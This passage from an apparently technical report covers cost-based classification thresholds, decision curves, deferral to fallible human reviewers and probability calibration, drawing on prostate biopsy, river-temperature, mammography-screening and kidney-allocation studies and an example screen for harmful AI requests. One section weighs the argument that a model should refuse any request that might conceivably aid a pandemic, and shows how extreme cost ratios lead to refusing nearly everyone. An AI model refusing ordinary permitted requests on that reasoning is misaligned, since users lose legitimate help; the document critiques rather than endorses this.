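Here TP is the number of positive cases the system stops, FP is the number of false alarms and N is the total number of cases. The factor p_t/(1 − p_t) equals 1/r, so when r is 100, 100 false alarms cancel the benefit of stopping one positive case. Ranking systems by net benefit or by expected cost gives the same order. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of stopping every case and of stopping none.

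In a 2016 example from Vickers and colleagues, 100 men have raised levels of a protein linked to prostate cancer, and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. Using a new blood marker, doctors would biopsy 72 of the men and find 22 of the cancers. Compared with biopsying every man, this would miss three cancers and avoid 25 needless biopsies. The marker is therefore worth using only if a missed cancer is less than 25/3, or about 8.3, times as bad as a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 16.7% for biopsying every man and 16.4% for using the marker, but at 20% the marker has the higher net benefit.

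For the example screen, net benefit can be expressed as the number of harmful requests caught per 10,000 requests, minus the false alarms. A screen that stops nothing always has a net benefit of 0.

| Cost ratio | Stop everything | Keep the current threshold | Reset the threshold for this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −890 | −74 | 28 |
| 100 | 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 82 | 93 |

If a missed case is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, refusing every request is better than keeping the current threshold, even though the screen still separates the two kinds of request as well as before. Resetting the threshold is better than either.

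A decision curve shows whether disagreement about the ratio affects which system to choose, though not which ratio is right. If one system has the highest net benefit at every ratio that anyone seriously proposes, the choice of system is settled, and only the threshold remains to be chosen. The range of ratios has to suit the application. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) compares screens for opioid misuse at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1. A comparison of safeguards against weapons requests would need to include thresholds well below 0.01.

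Net benefit also detects calibration errors that AUROC misses. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer hears that his risk is 4% and declines a biopsy.

### When one miss could be a catastrophe

As the cost ratio r rises, the threshold of 1/(1 + r) eventually falls below the probability the classifier gives almost any case. At a ratio of 10,000, the best threshold for the example screen stops 90% of harmless requests, and the expected cost is only 5% lower than if every request were refused. At 100,000, the screen passes about 70 of the 9,900 harmless requests, and at a million, it passes one or two.

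Some people would accept this. They could argue that a model should refuse any request that might conceivably help someone start a pandemic, because no number of annoyed users adds up to millions of deaths. The arithmetic is sound. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives a playful version in which Socrates values knowledge at 1,000 and so should pursue it even if his chance of success is only 0.001. Jeffrey points out that Pascal's wager on the existence of God has the same form.

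The argument often uses the wrong number in the ratio, though. The number for a miss should be the expected harm from letting one harmful request through, and most such requests would not lead to a pandemic. If a pandemic were as bad as a billion false alarms, and one miss in 100,000 caused a pandemic that would not otherwise have happened, the average miss would be as bad as 10,000 false alarms, not a billion. That ratio is still high enough to make the example screen refuse nearly everyone.

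Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. At a ratio of a million, the company has to know whether a request's chance of being harmful is above or below one in a million. Reviewers would have to read about 3 million similar requests without finding a harmful one to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below that. Models can be too inaccurate even when much less accuracy is needed. In the 2016 prostate example, using a statistical model at very low thresholds was worse than biopsying every man because the model was slightly miscalibrated.

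Poor estimates don't justify treating a small probability as zero. If the chance is equally likely to be one in 10 million or one in 100,000, the average is about one in 200,000, and the cost rule uses the average. But 99% of that average comes from the higher guess, so the decision depends almost entirely on an untested number.

One response is to stop relying on the probability. Jeffrey describes the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the company knows its cost ratio is 100 but has no idea how common harmful requests are, minimax sets the example screen's threshold at −0.47. The screen then stops 68% of harmless requests, and its expected loss is 0.68 per request whatever the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, that is more than twice the lowest possible expected loss, because the threshold is the one that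 would be best if 16% of requests were harmful. Jeffrey calls the criterion a counsel of extreme pessimism, but it does not refuse every request here, because doing so would produce a loss of 1 per request if none were harmful.

Some false alarms also do serious harm, which the catastrophe argument tends to leave out. Suppose a miss does a million units of harm and an ordinary false alarm does one. If one needless refusal in 10,000 held up work on a vaccine or a security repair and also did a million units of harm, the average false alarm would do about 101 units. A miss would then be about 9,900 times as harmful as the average false alarm, rather than a million times. The one-in-10,000 figure is as speculative as the chance of a catastrophe, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

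The case for very low thresholds is strongest for narrow topics. A company can treat a missed case as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm for questions about making pathogens more contagious, and refuse nearly all of them, while using a far lower ratio for questions about cooking or tax. Using the extreme ratio for every request would amount to withdrawing the product. That may be the right decision for a sufficiently dangerous system, but it requires comparing all the product's benefits with all its risks, and a threshold formula is a poor way to do that.

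### Whose judgement is it?

All these methods require someone to judge how bad each error is. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and they have long disagreed about whether scientists can leave that judgement to others. The developer of a classifier faces the same question, and might prefer to report a probability and let someone else choose the threshold.

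Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists cannot avoid putting a value on errors. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much is enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

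Jeffrey replies that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. His example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, and the claim doesn't specify which use is intended, so a scientist cannot work out how bad it would be to accept it by mistake. A general scientific law is relevant to so many decisions that no single value describes how bad an error would be.

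Rudner anticipated this reply. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also requires a value judgement. Reporting a probability doesn't seem to imply accepting it in this sense, because a person can report a best estimate without treating it as settled. But producing the estimate does involve choices where it matters how bad each kind of error would be. The developer of a harm classifier has to decide whether a borderline request counts as harmful, how many examples of rare harms to collect, and when the calibration is good enough to release.

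Heather Douglas argued in a 2000 paper that inductive risk arises throughout research, including when scientists classify ambiguous evidence, before anyone accepts a final hypothesis. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she goes on to reject the ideal itself. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by looking at the form in which they have to communicate their results. Similarly, a developer whose classifier reports "low", "medium" or "high" risk instead of a number has already chosen two thresholds.

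Rudner and Jeffrey disagree less than they seem to about choosing a threshold. Setting a threshold means choosing an action, and Jeffrey accepts that a rational choice of action depends on the value of its outcomes. His argument gives a developer who sells one classifier to many customers a good reason to supply calibrated probabilities, since a children's charity and a security firm will weigh missed cases and false alarms differently. But a company whose model refuses requests automatically has to weigh those errors itself, because nobody downstream makes the choice.

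## Adding deferral: two thresholds and a fallible reviewer

So far the system could only pass a case or stop it. If it can also defer a case to a reviewer, it needs two thresholds. It passes cases below the lower one, stops cases above the upper one, and defers the cases in between.

Chow worked out the simplest version in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Every error has a loss of 1, and every case the classifier declines to decide has a loss of c. If the classifier picks the likelier of the two categories, its chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it should decline when that chance exceeds c. With c = 0.1, it decides cases with p below 0.1 or above 0.9 and declines the rest. Once c reaches 0.5, it should decide every case, because its chance of being wrong is never more than 0.5.

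### Unequal costs and a perfect reviewer

Now let a miss and a false alarm have different costs, and suppose the reviewer never errs. The review cost c includes the reviewer's time and the harm from delay. For a case with probability p of being positive, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass | p × C_FN |
| Defer | c |
| Stop | (1 − p) × C_FP |

Deferring is cheaper than passing when p is above c/C_FN, and cheaper than stopping when p is below 1 − c/C_FP. Those are the two thresholds. There is a band between them only if the first is lower than the second, which requires

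c < (C_FN × C_FP) / (C_FN + C_FP)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of a case at the two-action threshold, where passing and stopping are equally bad. No case has a higher expected cost if the system picks the better of those two actions, so a review can never reduce the expected cost by more than this.

This limit is always below C_FP. A review that costs as much as a false alarm is therefore never worth having, however bad a miss would be, because stopping the case avoids the miss at a lower cost. If a company's reviews cost more than a needless refusal, it should refuse its borderline requests.

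*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The review cost is below the limit of 300/103, or about 2.9, so there is a range of p in which the system defers. It passes cases with p below 0.010 (1/100), stops those with p above 0.667 (1 − 1/3), and defers the rest.

Without a reviewer, the threshold would be 3/103, or 0.029. Most of the band lies above that threshold, where the system would otherwise have stopped every case. The reviewer catches a few misses between 0.010 and 0.029, but in the rest of the band the reviewer's job is to find harmless cases and release them.

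### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Releasing cases is risky if the reviewer sometimes releases the wrong ones. Let m be the share of positive cases that the reviewer misses and f the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly stops. Deferring then costs

c + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP

and the system should defer when p lies between

(c + f × C_FP) / ((1 − m) × C_FN + f × C_FP)

and

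((1 − f) × C_FP − c) / ((1 − f) × C_FP + m × C_FN)

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time whatever the true label, m and f are both 0.1. At costs of 100, 3 and 1, the lower threshold becomes 1.3/90.3, or 0.014, and the upper one becomes 1.7/12.7, or 0.134. The lower threshold has hardly changed, but the upper one has fallen by four-fifths.

Stopping 100 cases that each have a 30% chance of being positive causes 70 false alarms and costs 210. Sending them all to a perfect reviewer would cost 100. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time also costs 100 in reviews, but misses 3 of the 30 positive cases and wrongly stops 7 of the harmless ones, for a total of 421. The three misses alone cost 300, more than all 70 false alarms. When each case has a 2% chance of being positive, the same reviewer has few positives to miss, so reviewing 100 cases costs about 149, compared with 200 for passing them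 all and 294 for stopping them all.

The upper threshold falls so far because a review is useful only if its result could change what happens to the case. If p is 0.5 and this reviewer judges the case harmless, the probability that it is positive drops to 0.1, which is still well above the two-action threshold of 0.029. The system should therefore stop the case whatever the reviewer decides. A verdict of "harmless" justifies passing the case only when p is below about 0.21, and between 0.134 and 0.21 the benefit of the review is smaller than its cost. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, apply the same reasoning to medical tests. A doctor should order another test only if it will reduce the expected loss from the final decision by more than the test costs.

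The band narrows quickly as the reviewer's accuracy falls:

| Reviewer's accuracy on both kinds of case | Defer when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 and 0.667 |
| 99% | 0.010 and 0.496 |
| 95% | 0.012 and 0.236 |
| 90% | 0.014 and 0.134 |
| 80% | 0.020 and 0.063 |
| 70% | 0.027 and 0.034 |

If the reviewer is less than about 67% accurate, the system should never defer. But a single accuracy figure can mislead, because missing a positive does much more harm than stopping a harmless case. For example, a reviewer who misses 2% of positives and wrongly stops 20% of harmless cases is right 89% of the time on an even mix of the two, as is one who misses 20% and wrongly stops 2%. The first should get cases with probabilities of being positive from 0.016 to 0.318, and the second only those from 0.013 to 0.085.

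The effect is also large in the example of the company that screens 10,000 requests, where a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. If a review costs 0.2, the company should defer requests with p between 0.002 and 0.8 when the reviewer is perfect, but only those with p between 0.0033 and 0.064 when the reviewer is right 90% of the time.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Misses | False alarms | Cost per request |
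|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 16 | 1,583 | 0.316 |
| Perfect reviewer | 4,293 | 4 | 0 | 0.121 |
| 90% reviewer, using the perfect reviewer's band | 4,293 | 13 | 420 | 0.257 |
| 90% reviewer, using the correct band | 3,036 | 10 | 548 | 0.218 |

If the company wrongly assumes that its reviewer is perfect, it pays for about 1,250 extra reviews and gets three more misses. The extra misses are requests that the screen rated highly suspicious but the reviewer let through. With these costs, the company does better to refuse the most suspicious requests automatically, although many people would expect those requests to need a human decision most. The company may still want to offer a human hearing to anyone it refuses, for fairness, and it would have to include that benefit in the costs.

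### When there are not enough reviewers

If the best band contains more cases than the reviewers can handle, the system should rank cases by expected saving, which is the cost of the better automatic action minus the cost of deferring, and defer those at the top. Yu and colleagues prove that this minimizes expected cost for any limit on the number of reviews. They also show that each additional review saves no more than the one before it.

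A review saves the most at the two-action threshold, where the system's expected cost of acting alone is highest. If a missed case costs 100, a false alarm costs 3, and a review by a perfect reviewer costs 1, stopping a case with p = 0.03 has an expected cost of 2.91, so a review saves 1.91. Stopping a case with p = 0.5 has an expected cost of 1.5, so a review saves 0.5. Ranking cases by how close p is to 0.5 would therefore give a different order from ranking them by how much a review saves.

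A quota has the same effect as a higher review cost. Suppose the company in the screening example has a perfect reviewer who can handle only about 1,600 requests instead of 4,293. If the company sends the requests with the highest expected saving, it selects those with p between 0.009 and 0.1, the same band it would choose without a quota if each review cost 0.9. The true cost is 0.2, so the quota has the same effect as adding 0.7 to it. The company should therefore pay at most 0.7 above the usual 0.2 for one more review. With the quota, its cost per request is 0.192, still much lower than the 0.316 with no reviewer.

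This equivalence is useful because requests arrive one at a time, and a company can't rank today's requests against tomorrow's. It can instead use past data to find the review cost that would produce the right number of reviews, and set both thresholds from that cost.

If a quota requires reviewers to handle exactly half of all cases, rather than at most half, some of those reviews may cost more than they save.

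### Learning when to defer

The formulas above assume that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Suppose a reviewer is right 99% of the time about requests in English and 70% of the time about requests in a language they read poorly. At costs of 100, 3 and 1, the system should send a request with p = 0.1 to this reviewer if it is in English and stop it if it is in the other language. The best choice therefore depends on the reviewer's accuracy on that kind of request as well as on the probability that the request is harmful.

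"Learning to defer" means training a system to take this into account. Madras and colleagues trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, using records of what the human expert had decided. Training could then improve accuracy on the cases the classifier would handle, while giving up some accuracy on those the expert handled better.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "defer" as an extra category that the model can choose. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct label, and also for choosing "defer" on cases that the expert got right. "Consistent" means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best division of cases between model and expert.

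Both methods need a record of human decisions and the correct answers. A company that has just hired its reviewers has no such record, and one that bought its classifier from a supplier may not be able to retrain it. Post-hoc deferral leaves the classifier unchanged. A second, usually much smaller model estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong about each case, and the system compares the expected cost of that error with the cost of a review. This requires only cases with known answers and an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. Whether the second model improves on the classifier's own probability has to be tested.

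### A test on river temperatures

Yu and colleagues studied this question with data from the Columbia River in the northwestern United States, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. Their classifier predicted whether the water would exceed 18°C on each day from August to November, using weather and river-flow measurements but not the water temperature or the date. They trained it on days before 2011, calibrated it on 2011 to 2014, and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, 55% of which were too warm. The classifier was right on 92.7% of the test days.

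Their post-hoc system, EcoTrust, estimated the classifier's chance of error from six kinds of signal, including the classifier's confidence, the disagreement among its component models, and the distance between a day's measurements and those in the training data. They used the same costs as above (100, 3 and 1), and in the main comparison they assumed a perfect reviewer.

| Policy | Share of days reviewed | Cost per day |
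|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |
| Cost-based threshold, no reviewer | 0% | 0.596 |
| EcoTrust's learned estimate of error | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's own confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |

Chow's rule had a lower cost than the learned estimate, EcoTrust, although EcoTrust was better at ranking days by how likely the classifier was to be wrong (AUROC 0.889, compared with 0.869 for confidence). But the cost depends on how accurate the estimates are near the threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure. When the classifier predicted a safe day, that threshold was a 1% chance of error. EcoTrust was trained on only 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on about 98 of them, which is too few to estimate a 1% risk well. EcoTrust sent an extra 13% of days to review, which accounts for most of the difference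 in cost.

The exact difference could easily change, since one more missed day would have added 0.083 to the average daily cost, and two more under Chow's rule would have eliminated its advantage. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to one based on costs produced a bigger and more reliable gain, reducing the daily cost from about 2.6 to 0.596 without any reviewer. Deferral under Chow's rule then reduced it to 0.416.

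Judging deferral by the share of errors that reach reviewers can be misleading. An older hand-made rule sent 93.2% of the classifier's errors to review, more than any other policy, but it cost 1.244 a day, more than reviewing every day. The published figures imply that it let through six errors, all of them misses.

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, and the learned estimate beat Chow's rule on six of them. They then fitted a simpler correction to the same data, using only the classifier's confidence and its prediction. This also beat Chow's rule on six of the 12, and its average cost was statistically indistinguishable from EcoTrust's. Most of EcoTrust's advantage on those classifiers therefore seems to come from correcting badly calibrated probabilities, which doesn't require six kinds of signal. On a classifier that Yu and colleagues had deliberately made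 overconfident, EcoTrust reduced the cost from 1.478 to 0.566.

Two versions of learning to defer did worse, at 1.048 and 1.310 a day. But both used the fixed classifier and learned from 707 days of simulated expert decisions, so this is weak evidence about training a classifier and a deferral rule together.

Yu and colleagues also simulated reviewers who make mistakes. Deferral improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases. On the days EcoTrust deferred, the classifier was right 93.05% of the time, so that was the break-even point. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

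A reviewer below the 93% break-even point for accuracy can still save money by replacing a few expensive misses with more cheap false alarms. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, EcoTrust cost 1.994 a day when it was set up for perfect reviewers and 1.563 when it used their true accuracy. Both figures are lower than the 2.6 for the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, but far higher than the 0.596 for a cost-based threshold with no reviewer.

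EcoTrust did so badly with poor reviewers partly because it could stop a day automatically only when p was above 0.5. It had to pass or defer a day with p = 0.3, whereas the two-threshold rule would stop that day whenever the reviewer was less than about 97% accurate. An organization adding reviewers to an existing classifier should therefore correct the classifier's own threshold first.

The last test applied the system to ten other river stations without retraining it, and the classifier was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. When a day's measurements are far enough from the training data, EcoTrust sets the chance of error to at least 50%, which is enough to trigger a review at these costs. This safeguard flagged every day at every station, so EcoTrust deferred every decision, at a cost of 1 a day. That was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten stations. Chow's rule deferred only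 8% to 36% of days and never had the lowest cost, because the classifier assigned high probabilities to its wrong predictions.

Deferring everything is a sensible response to an unfamiliar river, but it works only if there are enough good reviewers. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days for review at 10%, 30% or 50%, EcoTrust had to select the most important days, and it did hardly better than Chow's rule. With reviewers who were right 95% of the time and half of all days under review, EcoTrust had a cost of 1.773, compared with 1.778 for Chow's rule. The safeguard had detected that the data were unfamiliar but could not identify which predictions were wrong.

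Yu and colleagues chose the costs for illustration rather than measuring them. The prediction task was also easy, since a model using only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than their classifier. The most serious limit for deferral is that the reviewers were simulated and made mistakes at random. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard cases, which are the ones a deferral system sends them.

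### Real reviewers in breast cancer screening

The best evidence with real reviewers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. According to Lund University's account of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram in standard screening. The trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second radiologist, so the second reading was a form of deferral. A program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

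*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These are the nearest thing to a count of misses, although some may not have been visible at screening.

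| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates are from an earlier analysis that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. In that analysis, AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

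The trial met its goal of showing that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, and they don't establish that AI support reduced them. Still, a policy that removes close to half of the reading work without a large increase in misses is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

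The rise in the share of cancers found at screening needs careful interpretation. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the two years of follow-up, and some may be overdiagnoses, cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

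MASAI tested one complete arrangement, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing who got a second reading and how much from marking suspicious areas. It also did not compare different score thresholds or test letting the program clear women without any radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of two versions of a mammogram-reading program, suggests why clearing women this way would be risky. The older version, 1.7, has the same version number as the one MASAI used. It gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and to 45.0% of interval cancers. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, radiologists would not have seen about one in eight of the cancers found at screening.

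Other trials have used AI to add reviews instead of removing them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the ScreenTrustCAD study kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists made their own readings without seeing the AI's result, which kept their judgements independent of it, but the design saved no first or second readings.

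Independence matters because the deferral formulas use a fixed miss rate for the reviewer. Sánchez reports that in some studies, readers became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and that training physicians about AI did not prevent wrong advice from misleading them. This evidence comes from smaller or non-randomized studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a reviewer who sees a low score will miss more cases than they would without it. An organization should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy under their working conditions, including whatever the system shows them.

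It is also unclear how well MASAI's results would apply in other countries. Kalyan Sivasailam, the head of an Indian radiology AI company, told the Press Trust of India that India lacks Sweden's standardized equipment and organized national screening. A larger trial began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

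### Deferring because the estimate is uncertain

The two-threshold rule treats p as known. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, instead defer cases when the data are too limited to show which side of the threshold p is on.

Pollack and colleagues studied kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, where nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient. The organization handling a kidney normally offers it to patients in ranked order. If it expects the kidney to be hard to place, it can skip ahead to find a taker before the organ deteriorates, but this is unfair to the patients it skips. The study counted a kidney as hard to place if nobody in the first 100 places on the list accepted it, and treated leaving such a kidney in the normal sequence as twice as bad as needlessly skipping patients. With this cost ratio of 2, the two-action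 threshold for skipping ahead is a one-in-three chance that the kidney is hard to place.

Their system, the Arbitrator, uses two sets of readable rules that group kidneys by features such as the donor's age and the amount of scarring. For each group, it calculates a 99% confidence interval for the share of kidneys that are hard to place. A rule set recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. In one group of good-quality kidneys, the interval ran from 6% to 8%, so the rule set recommended keeping to the list. In another group with more scarring, it ran from 29% to 51%, which includes the threshold of one in three, so the rule set made no recommendation. The Arbitrator acts if both rule sets make the same recommendation or only one makes a recommendation. It defers the kidney if neither makes one or if their recommendations differ.

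The two rule sets recommended the same action for 79.4% of the 21,574 test kidneys, and only one made a recommendation for another 14.2%. The Arbitrator therefore decided 93.5% of cases and deferred the other 6.5%.

This rule does not account for the reviewer's cost or accuracy. As data accumulates, the intervals narrow and the Arbitrator defers fewer kidneys, even if reviews are inexpensive and accurate. Suppose the data showed that almost exactly half of a group of kidneys were hard to place. The Arbitrator would skip the list for all of them and be wrong half the time, although a surgeon who looked at each kidney might be able to tell which were hard to place. The Arbitrator can also defer needlessly, when an interval includes the threshold but the reviewer has no more information than the system. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear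 Programming*, analyse a similar rule that leaves a case undecided when the data cannot settle it. They show that the rule minimizes worst-case regret (the extra loss compared with the best decision), but only if leaving the case undecided has no greater worst-case regret than either action.

The test results suggest that the Arbitrator deferred too few kidneys, or at least missed many of the right ones. When both rule sets agreed, their decision matched the historical outcome 85% of the time. When only one made a recommendation, the match was 57% or 61%, depending on which. A more complex model, XGBoost, did better on those kidneys, at about 65%. If the Arbitrator had deferred them to XGBoost as well, it would have deferred 20.6% of all kidneys, and the average cost would have fallen from 0.143 to 0.135, before counting review costs. Each extra deferral would have saved about 0.055, where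 1 is the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence. The extra deferrals would be worthwhile only if a review cost less than 0.055.

XGBoost stood in for the human reviewer, so the study provides no evidence about how well surgeons or organ-placement staff would handle the deferred kidneys. The study also can't show how many kidneys the system would save. Of the 2,738 better-quality kidneys in the test data that went unused, the Arbitrator would have allocated 1,920 out of sequence. But Pollack and colleagues excluded donors whose kidneys had been allocated that way, so their data don't show whether anyone would have accepted those 1,920.

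Pollack and colleagues also tried deferring whole rules. Because the Arbitrator's rules are readable, a doctor can check 113 rules instead of 21,574 decisions. As a trial, they had an AI agent compare each rule with medical research. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight skipped the list because a blood test suggested kidney injury in the donor, although recent studies have found that such kidneys can do well after transplant. If the hospitals followed all the agent's recommendations, the system could still decide on 81% of kidneys automatically, but no doctors have checked the recommendations yet.

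## Calibrating scores and fixing the threshold on data

The cost formulas need a calibrated probability, and few classifiers produce one. A company usually starts with scores that put cases in a useful order and a limited number of cases that people have labelled as positive or harmless. Getting from there to a threshold takes five steps:

1. Hold out labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
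2. Use the calibration set to convert scores into probabilities.
3. Correct the probabilities if positives are more or less common in live use than in the calibration set.
4. Choose the threshold.
5. Count the misses and false alarms on the untouched test set.

The held-out test set should be a random sample of all incoming cases. If a company labels only the requests its current screen stops, it will have no examples of what the screen misses. The test set also needs enough positives to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a screen misses 5 of 100 harmful requests in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing that result needs a new test set, because they have now used the old one to choose the threshold.

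### Turning scores into probabilities

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the calibration set. A score s becomes the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(A × s + B))

and the developer picks the A and B that make the observed labels most likely. For the example screen, whose scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread, the curve has exactly the right shape. With A = −2 and B = 6.6, a score of 0.995 becomes 1/101, as it should. Platt scaling works with little data because it has only two numbers to fit. If the true relation has some other shape, the curve will be wrong somewhere, and often that is at the extremes, where there are few cases to pull it into place.

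Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose four groups of 100 calibration cases, in order of score, contain 0, 3, 1 and 6 positives. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, giving probabilities of 0%, 2%, 2% and 6%. The resulting step function can follow any rising shape, but it needs more data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) treats 200 calibration cases as enough. At a prevalence of 1%, 200 cases contain about two positives, far too few to place a threshold near 0.01.

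The bottom step of the staircase is especially dangerous when a miss does serious harm. Its probability is often exactly zero, because no positive in the calibration set scored that low. A system that uses zero as the true probability will pass those cases even if a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm. But 500 cases with no positives are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

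Developers of neural networks often use temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a single fitted number, the "temperature" T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.999 becomes 0.969 and a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.031, so an overconfident network becomes less extreme. In a two-way choice, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. Temperature scaling therefore can't repair probabilities that are all too low or all too high, and all too high is the usual fault when the training data contained too many positives. Platt scaling can repair them because B shifts the whole curve.

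All three methods keep the cases in the same order, except that isotonic regression creates ties. None of them makes a classifier better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Good calibration on average, bad calibration at the threshold

Developers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group cases by predicted probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of cases in its group.

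This average can be tiny even when the probabilities near the threshold are badly wrong. Suppose the example screen gave every request a third of its true probability of being harmful. The true probabilities average 1%, so the average gap would be 0.67 percentage points, which many developers would regard as excellent. But requests with a stated probability of 1/101 would have a true probability of 3/101. At a cost ratio of 100, the screen would miss 33 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 16, and its expected cost would rise by 23%.

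Grouping can hide further errors, because predictions that are too high and too low can cancel out within a group. With ten groups of equal width, 98% of the example company's requests fall in the lowest group, which covers probabilities from 0 to 0.1. Perfect calibration isn't sufficient either. A model that gave every request a probability of 0.01 would have no calibration error, but it would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish between requests.

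A better check uses only cases near the threshold. If the company labelled 10,000 random requests, about 1,690 would have probabilities between 0.005 and 0.02, and about 17 of those would be harmful. From 17 cases, the company could conclude only that the true rate in this band was probably between 0.6% and 1.6%. The same difficulty arose with EcoTrust, the river-temperature system, which estimated a 1% risk from 98 errors.

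### Correcting for prevalence

Developers often train on equal numbers of positive and harmless cases because positives are rare. The model's probabilities then reflect a prevalence of 50%. Elkan's correction for a change in prevalence then applies. If π is the prevalence in the data behind the probabilities and π′ is the prevalence in live use, the corrected probability is

p′ = (p × π′/π) / (p × π′/π + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π))

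Suppose a model trained on half positives gives a request a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and the live prevalence is 1%. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the other term in the denominator is 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.198. The corrected probability is 0.018/0.216, or 0.083. The odds have gone from 9:1 to 1:11, so eleven out of twelve such requests are harmless. The company should still refuse them at a cost ratio of 100, where the threshold is 0.0099, but not at a ratio of 10, where the threshold is 0.091.

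Skipping the correction would make the company refuse far too many harmless requests. It is just as easy to correct twice by mistake. If the calibration set already has the same mix of cases as live traffic, calibration accounts for prevalence, and a second correction would turn a correct 0.083 into 0.0009.

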